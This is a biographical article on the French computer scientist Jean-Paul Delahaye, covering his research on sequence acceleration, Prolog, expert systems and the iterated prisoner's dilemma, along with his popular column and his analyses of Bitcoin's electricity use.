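# Jean-Paul Delahaye: Lille computer scientist and Pour la Science columnist

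## Training and career at Lille

Jean-Paul Delahaye (born 1952) is a French mathematician and computer scientist, and professor emeritus at the University of Lille. French readers know him mainly for "Logique et calcul", his column on logic, mathematics and computing in *Pour la Science*, the French edition of *Scientific American*, where he has published since 1991. For more than forty years he has also done research in numerical analysis, logic programming, game theory and the theory of complexity. He shares his name with a French education official who writes on inequality in schools.

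Delahaye's degrees are all in mathematics. In *Conclusion : bon, concrètement comment aller de l'avant en médiation ?* (2015), an interview for the bulletin of the Société informatique de France, the French computing society, he lists an agrégation in 1976, a third-cycle doctorate in 1979 and a state doctorate in 1982. The agrégation is a competitive national examination that recruits teachers, chiefly for lycées. The third-cycle doctorate was a short research degree, and the state doctorate was a much longer one that opened the way to a professorship. France gave up this system of doctorates in 1984. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Claude Brezinski* page lists the 1982 thesis at Lille I, the city's science university, with Brezinski, a specialist in numerical analysis, as supervisor.

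Delahaye taught in secondary schools and in an IUT, a university institute that runs short technical courses, before joining the Lille science faculty. He became a professor of computer science there in 1988 and held the post until 2013, when he took emeritus status.

Delahaye dates his membership of the Laboratoire d'informatique fondamentale de Lille (LIFL) from 1982. Lille had a computing laboratory from 1961, but according to LIFL's scientific report (2004), the name LIFL dates only from 1983, when two teams backed by the CNRS, the national research agency, combined. That may be why other accounts say he joined in 1983. He was also deputy director until around December 1998, when Philippe Devienne replaced him, according to an earlier LIFL report (1999). On 1 January 2015, LIFL merged with LAGIS, a Lille laboratory for automatic control and signal processing, to form CRIStAL, according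 to the Université de Lille press release *CRIStAL* (2015). Delahaye moved to the new laboratory as an emeritus member.

### Making sequences converge faster

Delahaye's first research was on accelerating the convergence of sequences. Computers approximate many numbers by calculating the first terms of a sequence that converges to them, but some sequences converge slowly. The series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + … converges to pi, for instance, but after N terms the error is still about 1/N, so every further correct decimal requires ten times as many terms. An acceleration method combines the terms already computed into a new sequence with the same limit and a smaller error. In the strict sense, acceleration means that the new error divided by the old one tends to zero.

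Alexander Aitken's method, from 1926, is the classic one. Suppose that each error is a fixed multiple of the error before it. Then three consecutive terms s₀, s₁ and s₂ are enough to solve for the limit, which is

s₀ − (s₁ − s₀)² / (s₂ − 2s₁ + s₀).

Most sequences fit the assumption only roughly, so the formula usually gives an estimate. The first three partial sums of the series for pi are 4, 2.66667 and 3.46667. The step from the first to the second is −1.33333, and its square is 1.77778. The denominator is 3.46667 − 5.33333 + 4, or 2.13333. Dividing gives 0.83333, and 4 − 0.83333 = 3.16667. This is off by 0.025, and the series alone needs about forty terms to get that close. Two more terms of the series give two more estimates, 3.13333 and 3.14524. Applying the formula to all three estimates gives 3.14211, which uses only five terms of the series. The series alone needs nearly two thousand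 terms to be as accurate.

Aitken's formula does not always work so well. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to 1.64493, and the formula turns its first three partial sums (1, 1.25 and 1.36111) into 1.45. Further along the series, it roughly halves the error and never does much better. The ratio of each partial sum's error to the previous one tends to 1, so there is hardly any pattern of shrinkage to exploit. *Accelerable subsets of logarithmic sequences* (1990) calls such sequences "logarithmic".

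So the user has to pick a method, often without knowing what kind of sequence it will be applied to. *Acceleration of linear and logarithmic convergence* compared eleven methods on a wide range of test series and found only three that worked across that range: two transforms by David Levin and an algorithm by Brezinski. In *Automatic selection of sequence transformations*, Delahaye (1981) proposed letting the program choose among several transformations. He proved two theorems on the efficiency of such selection and supported them with numerical experiments.

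Delahaye already knew of one limit on selectors of this kind. He and his Lille colleague Bernard Germain-Bonne had shown that for some families of sequences, such as the strictly decreasing ones, no algorithm accelerates every member. Their *Résultats négatifs en accélération de la convergence* (1980) proves this by constructing, for any proposed algorithm, a sequence in the family that the algorithm fails to accelerate.

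Suppose an algorithm accelerates all of them. For a decreasing sequence that converges to 1, its answers also converge to 1, so at some step the answer is at least half as far from 0 as the current term. The algorithm has used only finitely many terms by then, so we can keep those terms and let the rest of the sequence decrease towards 1/2 instead. At some later step, the answer is again at least half as far from 0 as the current term. We keep every term up to that step, let the rest decrease towards 1/3, and continue in the same way. The resulting sequence is strictly decreasing and converges to 0, but infinitely often the algorithm's answer has at least half the error of the current term. The ratio of the two errors therefore cannot tend to zero, so the algorithm does not accelerate this sequence, contrary to the assumption.

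Delahaye and Germain-Bonne gave the name *rémanence* to the property that makes this splicing possible, and they found it in several families of sequences. One is the family of logarithmic sequences, which explains why numerical analysts had failed to find a method that accelerates all of them. Another consists of all the sequences that can be accelerated by some fixed continuous formula using the next few terms. Each sequence has a formula that works for it, but no single algorithm works for the whole family. An automatic selector is itself an algorithm, so no selector can always find the right formula. A longer list of methods doesn't solve the problem either. Under a mild condition on what counts as a reasonable method, even with an infinite list A₀, A₁, A₂, …, any given interval contains a convergent sequence of numbers that none of the methods accelerates.

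These theorems are worst-case results, so they rule out only a guarantee of success. The awkward sequence is constructed to defeat one particular algorithm and is unlikely to appear in a table of standard series, which is why three of the eleven methods compared could pass all the tests.

The proof also assumes little about the algorithm, which must only give each answer after finitely many terms. It may apply any function to the terms, computable or not, and may change functions at every step. In *Sur quelques limitations des algorithmes dans le traitement des suites*, Delahaye (1985) applied the same condition to other problems. Even if a sequence of real numbers is known to keep returning arbitrarily close to exactly two points, no algorithm can extract, from every such sequence, a subsequence that converges to one of the two. If a sequence either ends up repeating with a period below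 a known bound or wanders around infinitely many points, an algorithm can work out which, in the sense that its guesses are correct from some step onwards, but no algorithm can do this without the bound.

Proofs that a calculation is impossible normally rely on the theory of computable functions. Delahaye thought this theory was irrelevant here because the obstacle was the flow of information, and that obstacle would remain even for a machine able to evaluate functions that no real computer can.

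### Prolog and expert systems

By 1985 he had largely moved from sequences to logic programming. Speakers Academy's *Jean-Paul Delahaye*, a speakers' bureau profile, dates his work on sequences to 1977–1982 and on logic programming to 1982–1998. The main language of logic programming was Prolog, which Alain Colmerauer's group in Marseille had developed in the early 1970s.

A Prolog program consists of facts and rules instead of a list of instructions. In principle, the programmer describes the problem and the machine solves it. The facts might be that Anne is a parent of Bruno and that Bruno is a parent of Claire. A rule might be that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. When the user asks for a grandparent of Claire, the interpreter searches for values that satisfy the rule and returns Anne.

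In practice the order of the lines matters, because standard Prolog tries rules from top to bottom and conditions from left to right. Suppose the first rule about siblings is that X is a sibling of Y if Y is a sibling of X. The rule is logically sound, but to find out whether Anne is Paul's sibling, the interpreter first checks whether Paul is Anne's, then whether Anne is Paul's, and so on for ever. It never reaches the fact two lines below that would have answered the question. Prolog also has a command, the "cut", that makes the interpreter drop alternatives it has not yet tried, and a badly placed cut can lose answers that follow from the program.

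Every Prolog program has a declarative meaning (what follows from it as logic) and a procedural one (what the interpreter will actually compute), and the two can differ. This matters to anyone who wants to prove a program correct, since a proof about the logic may not hold for the run. Delahaye studied this difference for several years. The CSAuthors database's publication list, *Jean-Paul Delahaye*, includes a 1987 paper on how the two meanings diverge in programs with cuts, a 1988 paper on the semantics of Prolog interpreters, and the 1991 paper "Is there an Axiomatic Semantics for Standard Pure Prolog". Another 1991 paper deals with programming in three-valued logic. A third value besides true and false makes sense here because a question on which the interpreter runs forever gets neither answer.

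His work with Philippe Mathieu, a Lille colleague who later became his main partner in game theory, dealt with a similar gap in expert systems. These programs, popular in the 1980s, apply a specialist's knowledge in the form of if-then rules. They usually work by forward chaining, which starts from the known facts, applies every rule whose conditions those facts satisfy, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. This method is fast and easy to follow, but Mathieu and Delahaye (1994) point out in *A kind of logical compilation for knowledge bases* that it is incomplete once the rules contain negation.

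Forward chaining can miss conclusions that follow logically from its rules. Suppose the rules are "if the patient has a fever, call the doctor" and "if the patient does not have a fever, call the doctor". The doctor should be called either way, but forward chaining cannot conclude this until somebody takes the patient's temperature, because neither condition is among the known facts. It also cannot infer "it did not rain" from "if it rained, the grass is wet" and "the grass is not wet", because the rule only allows inference from rain to wet grass.

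Algorithms that find all such consequences exist, but they are often slow, and an expert system would have to run one at every consultation. Logical compilation instead rewrites the rule base once, before anyone uses it, so that plain forward chaining on the new version finds what it missed on the old. In the first example, the rewriting would add "call the doctor" as an unconditional conclusion, and in the second it would add the reversed rule, "if the grass is not wet, it did not rain". The preparation is slow and the new set of rules may be much larger, so the method suits a rule base that many people consult and that rarely changes. Work on the topic continued at Lille for some years. Delahaye and Mathieu both sat on the jury for Roussel (1997), *L'achèvement des bases de connaissances en calcul propositionnel et en calcul des prédicats*, a doctoral thesis that extended the completion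 of rule bases from simple propositions to statements about objects and their relations.

Delahaye also wrote a textbook, *Formal Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (1987). Its original French title, *Outils logiques pour l'intelligence artificielle* ("logical tools for artificial intelligence"), better reflects his approach. This was symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols. He returned to it decades later to compare it with neural networks.

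### Computer science as mathematics

In 2019 the Société informatique de France made Delahaye an honorary member and asked him how he saw computer science. He warned that his answer might displease. Delahaye wrote in *Membres d'honneur 2019* that he came from mathematics and liked computer science because it was mathematics.

Delahaye meant mathematics in a broad sense, which includes not only proving theorems but everything that people can conceive abstractly, using symbols and rules for handling them, and that yields necessary truths. His example was sorting. The problem of putting items in order does not depend on the period, the machine or even the physical universe, so beings in a parallel universe who had to sort things would find what we have found.

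Sorting five items is a small example that supports his claim. The items can be in 120 different orders. Each comparison between two items has two possible results, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 64 orders and seven at most 128. Any method that sorts by comparing pairs therefore needs at least seven comparisons in the worst case, whether a person or a machine does the sorting, and no future hardware will change that. His theorems on sequences were of the same kind, since they applied to every algorithm that uses finitely many terms per answer.

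Delahaye concluded that computer scientists did not belong in mathematics departments. He thought computing had arrived too suddenly for mathematicians to receive it properly, and they had already been slow to make room for logic and probability. In his view, computer scientists should not accept the authority of mathematics as it stood fifty years earlier. They needed a good deal of autonomy, which he thought they already had in the definition of academic fields and should also have in teaching.

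The serious objection to the first half of his statement long predates it. In their Turing Award lecture, "Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry" (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, argued that computer science is an empirical discipline. They saw each new machine or program as an experiment whose result one learns by watching it run. Their central example was the hypothesis that a physical system for manipulating symbols has the means for general intelligence. One has to test this by building such systems, seeing what they can do, and comparing them with people, because no definition of "symbol" or "program" settles it.

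Delahaye partly answers this by granting that somebody has to build the machines and set up the networks, but he thinks this succeeds only if one has first posed the problem in the abstract. His view can also accommodate many experiments. The numerical tests in his 1981 paper were trials on mathematical objects, and a correct calculation would give the same results anywhere. Newell and Simon's hypothesis is harder to accommodate, because it concerns what physical machines can achieve in the world as it happens to be, and it comes from the field in which Delahaye worked during the 1980s.

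The difficulty is clearer with cryptocurrencies, his newest subject in 2019. He praised it as a field where new ideas and situations force people every three months to revise what they had thought certain. The cryptography behind a digital currency may hold in any universe, but nobody can deduce from the axioms what its users and attackers will do next.

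## The "Logique et calcul" column and the books

Delahaye wrote his first popular articles around 1980, for small magazines read mostly by mathematics teachers. *La Recherche*, a general science monthly, published one in 1988. In October 1990 he sent an unsolicited article to *Pour la Science*, where he knew nobody, and a few days later someone from the magazine telephoned him. The article could not be published as it stood, but he reworked it with the editors and it appeared in January 1991. Delahaye told this story in his 2015 interview with the Société informatique de France to encourage colleagues who wanted to write for the public but did not know whom to ask.

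At first he wrote one article a quarter, then one every two months, and from 1998 one a month. Some short biographies describe the column as monthly from 1991, but his own count of 250 articles in the magazine by early 2015 supports the later date. A monthly column from January 1998 accounts for about 204 of them, leaving 46 for the first seven years, when a monthly column would have produced 84 articles. The file of his February 2018 column on his Lille website is numbered 294, apparently from the same count. If he has kept up the pace, the total should be close to 400 by the end of 2026.

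Delahaye chooses his own subjects, provided they suit the column's title. A journalist at the magazine called this "intellectual tourism", a phrase he happily adopted. Once he has a subject, he collects everything he can find on it, often fifty papers or more. He pays most attention to the latest work, so that even readers who know the field learn something. He compares the next stage to a student's revision for an exam. Then he writes the article and goes through the text about ten times. An article of 30,000 characters, or some 5,000 words, takes him about 40 hours.

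At the time of the interview, two people regularly checked his articles. Philippe Boulanger, his editor, insisted on understanding everything in them. Jean-François Colonna, a computer scientist known for his pictures of mathematical objects, read the drafts and sent many comments. Delahaye also often contacted the researchers whose work he was describing and, where possible, asked them to read the article before publication. In his view, a popular article takes as much work as a research paper, and its mistakes are more likely to be noticed because it has many more readers, some of them very sharp.

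He had two main reasons for starting. One was to reach more readers, since research papers have few, whatever the journal. The other was to avoid confining himself to a narrow specialism, a tendency he finds worrying in research generally. He adds that taxpayers have a right to know what researchers do. He had also learned a great deal from popular science himself, beginning with *Science et Vie* at the lycée. Two of his later research topics, Kolmogorov complexity and game theory, grew out of articles for the public.

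Nobody at his university encouraged his popular writing. He sometimes felt that his colleagues, the university and the CNRS might disapprove of it, and even that it might damage his career. Looking back in 2015, he thought it had not done so. A letter in Inference's *Letters to the editors* (2017), by someone who had corresponded with Delahaye but did not know him personally, praises his accessible accounts of modern cryptography and his broad knowledge of mathematics and computing, which it contrasts with the narrowness of most current research.

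### Teaching by example

Delahaye thinks a good subject has examples simple enough to show exactly what is at stake. He considers a subject unsuitable if nobody can explain it without writing a formula every other line. He applies the same principle to proof by induction, the standard way to prove that a statement P(n) holds for every whole number n. Such a proof must establish P(0) and show that P(n) always implies P(n+1). Delahaye is convinced that people understand much better if the teacher proves P(0), then shows why P(0) implies P(1), and perhaps why P(1) implies P(2).

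The first odd numbers, for example, always add up to a square. One dot is a square of side 1. Three more dots, placed along two sides and round the corner, make a square of side 2, and five more make a square of side 3. Anyone who has drawn this can see that the next border needs seven dots and that another border can always be added. In algebra, the general step is n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)².

The method depends on the choice of example. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. None of the early cases is a reason for the next. Delahaye's version of induction avoids this problem because he asks why P(0) *implies* P(1), rather than only checking that both are true.

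### A column about Bitcoin's electricity

In *La folie électrique du Bitcoin* ("Bitcoin's electrical madness", February 2018), Delahaye asked whether currencies such as bitcoin could ever replace the dollar and the euro, and calculated how much electricity that would take. He left open the question of whether bitcoin was a fraud, which economists were debating at the time.

He begins with how the currency works. A network of computers that anyone may join, rather than a central bank, keeps a shared register of all accounts, called the blockchain. To attract volunteers to do the checking, the system gave one of them 12.5 new bitcoins every ten minutes, plus transaction fees. The winner was the first to solve a puzzle that requires computing a function called SHA256 repeatedly, so the fastest machines had the best chance. This contest is known as "proof of work", and the contestants are "miners".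 They soon moved from ordinary computers to graphics cards, and then to chips that compute only SHA256. By January 2018 the network was computing it about 14 billion billion times a second.

When the price of gold rises, new mines open, and when it falls, the least profitable ones close. Bitcoin miners behave the same way, so within a few months their costs adjust to their income. Delahaye estimated that miners spend about half of that income on electricity, while optimists said 30% or less and pessimists 60% or more.

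Miners received 12.5 bitcoins every ten minutes, or 657,000 a year, worth about 7.6 billion euros at the price on 1 January 2018. If electricity costs five cents a kilowatt-hour, 30% of that sum buys about 45 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) and 60% about 90. Delahaye's own ranges were 35 to 50 for the optimists and 70 to 100 for the pessimists. Actual consumption was still only 18 by the optimists' estimate or 36 by the pessimists', because the price had risen more than fourteenfold in a year and the miners had not caught up.

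Delahaye compared the value of all the bitcoins in circulation, about 230 billion dollars, with that of all dollar banknotes, about 1,500 billion. For bitcoin to match the banknotes, its price would have to rise five or six times. Its annual electricity use would rise with it, to between 175 and 250 terawatt-hours on the optimistic estimate and between 350 and 500 on the pessimistic one. France used 468 terawatt-hours in 2015. Including the money in current accounts would triple these figures, and the pessimistic one would reach a third of all the electricity used in the United States. He concluded that bitcoin could hardly replace the dollar or the euro.

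Delahaye's 2022 estimates of bitcoin's electricity use were about half what his 2018 reasoning predicted. By early 2022 bitcoins were worth around 1,000 billion dollars, some four times as much as in 2018, so miners should have been using 140 to 200 terawatt-hours, or 280 to 400 on the pessimistic view. He instead estimated a minimum of 50 and a probable figure two to four times higher. The likely reason is an assumption he had stated openly. The number of new bitcoins halves every four years, and he had left this out because he expected rising fees to make up for it. In 2020 the reward fell to 6.25 bitcoins, but fees remained a small part of miners' income. If the halving is included, his method gives 70 to 100 or 140 to 200, which fits his 2022 estimates well. The link between price and electricity held, but electricity use was a smaller obstacle for bitcoin than he thought, and each halving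 reduces it further unless the price doubles.

A box in the column gives the best argument from bitcoin's defenders. They see little reason to worry about bitcoin because mining it would cost only about 10 billion dollars a year once the miners had caught up with the price, while mining gold costs around 100 billion. Delahaye gives the critics' reply that gold has other uses, for instance in electronics. The critics add that if bitcoin rose fifteenfold, enough to rival dollars in notes and current accounts, mining it would cost more than mining gold.

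### His case against proof of work

In 2018 Delahaye was not sure that Bitcoin could do without its contest. To forge an entry in the register, someone would have to redo the calculations the whole network had done since that entry and pay for as much electricity. He thought any other way of choosing the winner would probably remove this protection.

He had been more enthusiastic at first. In *Le Bitcoin, première crypto-monnaie*, Delahaye (2014) presented the currency as a product of cryptographic methods that do things people had believed impossible. The same year, in the column *Les preuves de travail*, he described proof of work as a general tool with several good uses, such as limiting spam. If a computer must spend one second on a puzzle before sending each email, an ordinary user hardly notices, but sending a million messages takes more than eleven days.

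By 2022 he had decided that the contest was a design error that newer currencies had corrected, as he wrote in *Le réseau Bitcoin, une erreur follement coûteuse*, an opinion piece for CNRS Le Journal. Those currencies use "proof of stake", in which each participant deposits some of the currency as a pledge and has a chance of winning proportional to the deposit. Someone with 5% of the deposits wins 5% of the time, just as someone with 5% of the computing power does in Bitcoin. But depositors can take their money back, whereas miners can't recover the electricity they use. Running the transactions themselves takes at most a thousandth of the electricity that the contest does.

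Both methods favour the rich, which Delahaye considers unavoidable. If the system simply drew a name from the list of participants, anyone could register 99 false names beside one honest competitor's and win 99 times out of 100. Since nobody has to show an identity card, the system must demand something that costs money. In *Comment être juste avec des anonymes ?* (2022), he turned this difficulty into a mathematical game, and he gave it to the readers of *Pour la Science* in June of that year, in *Des cryptomonnaies sobres en énergie ?*

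He saw two possible policies. China had banned all cryptocurrencies in 2021, but this had pushed miners to other countries, especially the United States. Sweden wanted Europe to ban only proof of work, which Delahaye called the sole cause of the waste. The book *Au-delà du Bitcoin* ("Beyond Bitcoin"), published that August, introduces the many currencies that followed Bitcoin, such as Ethereum and Cardano. Ethereum, the largest of them, switched from proof of work to proof of stake a few weeks later and cut its electricity use by more than 99%.

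Defenders of Bitcoin object that such comparisons omit the energy banks use to complete a payment. Michel Khazzaka (2022), in *Bitcoin*, points out that most ordinary payments are only authorisations, which banks must still clear and settle among themselves, while a bitcoin payment is final. This is a reasonable reply to people who compare one bitcoin payment with one card payment, but it does not answer Delahaye's main point, because a payment on a proof-of-stake network also settles without a bank and uses far less electricity.

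Whether proof of stake is as secure as proof of work is harder to settle. Delahaye wrote that most specialists considered the two methods equally safe, and that no proof-of-stake currency had yet suffered a successful attack. But the Académie des technologies (2023) describes proof of work as the best-known and safest method, in a text that also discusses its energy use. A few years without a successful attack is also weak evidence. Delahaye's own argument of 2018 weakens his case too, because someone rewriting old entries would have to use the electricity again but would not have to put up the deposits again. Proof-of-stake systems need extra rules to prevent this, such as confiscating the deposits of cheats. In a January 2023 talk to cybersecurity specialists, *Lutte des cryptomonnaies*, Delahaye set out the case for proof of stake against those who call proof of work indispensable.

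### Books on numbers, logic and games

Many of Delahaye's books grew out of the column. The best known is *Le fascinant nombre pi* (1997), about the history of pi and the ways of calculating it, from the geometry of antiquity to computers. The subject was livelier than it sounds. In 1995 Simon Plouffe, working with David Bailey and Peter Borwein, had found a new formula for pi, an infinite sum whose terms have the form

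(1/16ᵏ) × (4/(8k + 1) − 2/(8k + 4) − 1/(8k + 5) − 1/(8k + 6)), for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The first term is 3.13333, and the second brings the total to 3.14142. More surprising than this speed was that the powers of 16 allow a computer to work out a distant digit of pi, in base 16, without calculating the digits before it. Plouffe and colleagues found the formula by a computer search and proved it afterwards. Delahaye later devoted a column, *Mathématiques expérimentales* (2005), to mathematicians who, because of discoveries like this, regard their subject as an experimental science and use computers to suggest conjectures.

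*Merveilleux nombres premiers* (2000) covers prime numbers in the way the earlier book covered pi. Delahaye once gave a talk on primes to lycée pupils and mentioned that logarithms describe how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. A teacher told him afterwards that the class had not yet studied logarithms, and he considered this his own mistake. He could instead have said that about one number in 14 is prime near a million, one in 21 near a billion, and one in 28 near a trillion. *Pythagore à la plage* (2025) is a gentler introduction to Pythagoras and his school's belief that everything is number. It also covers the golden ratio and the uses of primes.

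The collections on logic are closer to his research. *Logique, informatique et paradoxes* (1995) ranges from Turing machines and quantum cryptography to forward chaining, the method of reasoning he was then studying with Mathieu. *La logique, un aiguillon pour la pensée* (2012) gathers later columns on logic. He explains his attitude to paradoxes most clearly in the November 1997 column *Statut mathématique des contradictions*. He argues that mathematicians, like physicists, work with provisional theories, and that they can use a contradiction to find which "obvious" principle to give up. The Greeks assumed that any two lengths are whole-number multiples of some common unit, but this is false for the side and diagonal of a square. Once mathematicians dropped the assumption, the irrational numbers enriched arithmetic instead of ruining it.

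Kurt Gödel's theorem is a different kind of shock because no repair can remove it. Delahaye tells its story in *Aux frontières des mathématiques* (2025), which opens in Königsberg on 7 September 1930, when Gödel, aged 24, announced the theorem to a meeting of logicians and philosophers. *Does mathematics reveal everything about itself?* (2025), a Radio France programme featuring Delahaye as a guest, summarises the theorem as showing that no mathematical theory can reveal everything about its objects.

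That is slightly too strong, because the theorem applies only to consistent theories that include enough arithmetic and whose axioms a machine could list. Alfred Tarski later showed that it does not apply to elementary geometry, suitably formulated. For any theory that meets the conditions, Gödel built a statement G about whole numbers which amounts to "this theory does not prove G". If the theory proved G, it would have proved a falsehood. So if the theory proves only truths, it cannot prove G, and G is true. Adding G as an axiom produces a larger theory that has an unprovable statement of its own.

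In *Jeux mathématiques et mathématiques des jeux* (1998), Delahaye argues that playing is already doing mathematics, and that this is why games have led to so many deep theories. *Culturomics* (2013), which he wrote with Nicolas Gauvrit, a specialist in the psychology of reasoning, is the furthest from the column's usual subjects. It draws on Google's collection of more than five million digitised books, dating from the sixteenth century to the present, which a notice in the review pages *À lire* called the largest ever assembled. Researchers can use the collection to chart how often a word appears in print from year to year. These charts need careful interpretation because each book counts once, however many people read it.

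### Prizes

The Société mathématique de France gave Delahaye its d'Alembert prize in 1998 for his popular books and articles, especially *Le fascinant nombre pi*. The society's *Vous aimez les maths ?* (2019) describes the prize as worth 2,000 euros and given every two years to a person or group that has helped bring mathematics to a wide public. Biographical notes also list a 1999 prize for popular science authors from the French ministry of education and research.

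Delahaye became an honorary member of the Société informatique de France in 2019. In his thank-you speech, he recalled the articles he had offered the society and the events he had taken part in, most recently a day on cryptocurrencies.

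## Research with Philippe Mathieu and Hector Zenil

Delahaye often finishes a popular article wanting to do research on its subject, and he went on to do so with game theory and Kolmogorov complexity. The article on games was probably "L'altruisme récompensé ?" ("Altruism rewarded?"), published in *Pour la Science* in 1992. That year, he and Philippe Mathieu, his collaborator on expert systems, described their own experiments in an internal LIFL report.

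### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, but two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when cooperating would have given them 3. In the iterated version, the same players meet many times without knowing when the game will end, so each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. A strategy is a rule for choosing each move.

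Around 1980 the American political scientist Robert Axelrod held tournaments between strategies submitted by other researchers as computer programs. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Axelrod later advised players not to be envious, not to defect first, to return both cooperation and defection, and not to be too clever.

The Lille researchers disagreed with the last piece of advice. In *Our Meeting With Gradual* (1996), Delahaye, Mathieu and their doctoral student Bruno Beaufils introduced a strategy called *gradual*, which cooperates until the opponent defects. After the opponent's Nth defection, it defects N times and then cooperates twice. Its moves therefore depend on the whole history of the game, while tit-for-tat's depend only on the opponent's last move. Delahaye and Mathieu jointly directed Beaufils's thesis, *Modèles et simulations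 informatiques des problèmes de coopération entre agents* (2000).

Here are nine rounds against an opponent that defects only in rounds 1 and 5 (C is cooperation, D is defection):

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's move | D | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | C | |
| *Gradual*'s move | C | D | C | C | C | D | D | C | C | |
| Opponent's points | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 22 |
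| *Gradual*'s points | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 27 |

Full cooperation would have given each player 27 points, so the two defections lowered the opponent's score by 5 and left *gradual*'s unchanged. Against tit-for-tat, the same moves would have given both players 25.

In a tournament of twelve strategies with 1,000 rounds per game, *gradual* came first with 33,416 points and tit-for-tat second with 31,411. The two did equally well against seven of the twelve. Most of *gradual*'s lead came from three opponents that ignore the other player's moves. It outscored tit-for-tat by 805 points against one that repeats cooperate, cooperate, defect, by 221 against one that repeats defect, defect, cooperate, and by 567 against one that plays at random. It scored 84 points fewer than tit-for-tat against permanent defection, because it keeps returning to cooperation.

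The other 496 points came from *mistrust*, which is tit-for-tat with a defection as its first move. When tit-for-tat meets *mistrust*, each copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting for the whole game and average 2.5 points a round. *Gradual* punishes the first defection once and then cooperates twice whatever its opponent does, so both players cooperate from the fourth round on. This result is the best argument for *gradual*, because its other gains depend on how many unresponsive opponents are on the list.

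*Pour la Science* then invited readers to submit strategies for a variant in which a player can permanently stop playing with an opponent. The winner was a relative of *gradual* that punished more harshly, with one, three, six and then ten defections. The team also looked for improvements with a genetic algorithm, a program that mixes and mutates candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. They described strategies by 19 parameters, allowing about 8.6 × 10¹⁵ combinations, and ranked each candidate against 34 known strategies. One of the resulting strategies beat *gradual*. Unlike *gradual*, it also counts the defections an opponent makes during a punishment. Beaufils and colleagues concluded that complexity could be an advantage, contrary to Axelrod's advice.

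### Complete classes

All these scores depend on which strategies take part. A strategy that exploits naive cooperators will win a tournament that has enough of them. In *Complete Classes of Strategies for the Classical Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Beaufils, Delahaye and Mathieu (1998) sought a more objective test by entering every strategy of a given kind.

The simplest useful class contains all the strategies that depend only on the previous round and involve no chance. Each one specifies a first move and a reply to each of the four possible previous rounds. That makes five choices between two moves, or 2⁵ = 32 strategies, which automatically include tit-for-tat. If a strategy can use its own last move and the opponent's last two, there are 1,024 strategies, and with two moves on each side there are 262,144.

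This prevents researchers from choosing convenient opponents, but the class is not a neutral sample of all possible behaviour. Several of the 32 descriptions produce the same strategy. Permanent defection appears four times because its replies to rounds in which it cooperated are never used. Permanent cooperation also appears four times, while tit-for-tat appears only once. Researchers must also still choose how much memory to allow.

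Mathieu and Delahaye (2017), in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used complete classes both to discover strategies and to test them. They also collected 17 deterministic strategies, mostly from earlier research, and 13 that involve chance. They based their main ranking on an evolutionary competition that begins with 100 copies of each strategy. Each strategy gets descendants in proportion to its score, and the process repeats with the new population, keeping the total size constant. Permanent defection does well at first but declines once the strategies it exploits have died out.

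*winner12* won the competition among the 1,024 strategies and led to a simpler one, *t_spiteful*, which plays tit-for-tat until the opponent defects twice in a row and then always defects. *winner21* came from a second class of 1,024 strategies, which use their own last two moves and the opponent's last one. The fourth new strategy, *spiteful_cc*, cooperates twice and then plays *spiteful*, an old strategy that cooperates until the opponent defects and then always defects.

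For the largest test, the two researchers drew 1,250 strategies at random from each of four classes, with memories of two, three, four and five moves on each side. They added the 17 deterministic strategies and the four new ones, making 5,021 in all, and ran the competition twenty times. New strategies took the first three places, and *gradual* came fourth. In the study's final ranking, *t_spiteful* is first, followed by *spiteful_cc*, *winner12* and *gradual*, with tit-for-tat seventh. Changing the payoffs to 2, 1, 0 and 0 made little difference in a smaller competition, but *gradual* did worse in short games.

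The two best strategies of 2017 never forgive an opponent who has gone too far, although Delahaye and Mathieu had told readers in an earlier *Pour la Science* article, *Des surprises dans le monde de la coopération*, that it is better to be forgiving than resentful. Their explanation is that tit-for-tat is not severe enough and *spiteful* is slightly too severe, so mixtures of the two do best. But these games have no accidental moves, and the ranking may not hold where players make errors. If one of two copies of *spiteful* playing each other defects by mistake, both soon stop cooperating for good.

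Their claim that evolutionary algorithms do not seem to find robust new strategies is hard to reconcile with the genetic algorithm's success in 1996. It also conflicts with *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), in which Harper, Knight and colleagues used such algorithms to train strategies against more than 170 opponents. All the trained strategies won standard tournaments. However, training against known opponents may not prepare a strategy for unfamiliar ones, and the Lille winners did well against strategies quite different from the classes that produced them.

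*Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments, because most earlier results came from a few tournaments with somewhat arbitrary opponents. Summarizing the study, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology (2025) reports that success depends heavily on adapting to the environment, and that winners tend to be nice, clever and slightly envious. The finding on cleverness supports the Lille team against Axelrod, but the importance of the environment makes it less likely that any strategy is best everywhere, which is a broader reason for caution about rankings.

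Delahaye and Mathieu's later work focuses less on finding the best strategy. In *Softening and Hardening in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), they asked whether cooperative or aggressive behaviour does better in general. Their first method divides classes of strategies into cooperative and aggressive subclasses and compares their results. The second makes the strategies in a set softer or harder and compares the results with those of the original set. In the class of 32, for example, tit-for-tat becomes *spiteful* by changing one of its replies, so that after defecting against a cooperator it defects again instead of cooperating. The results were stable across very different sets of strategies, and they agreed with the classical view of the game while refining and qualifying it.

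### The complexity of short strings

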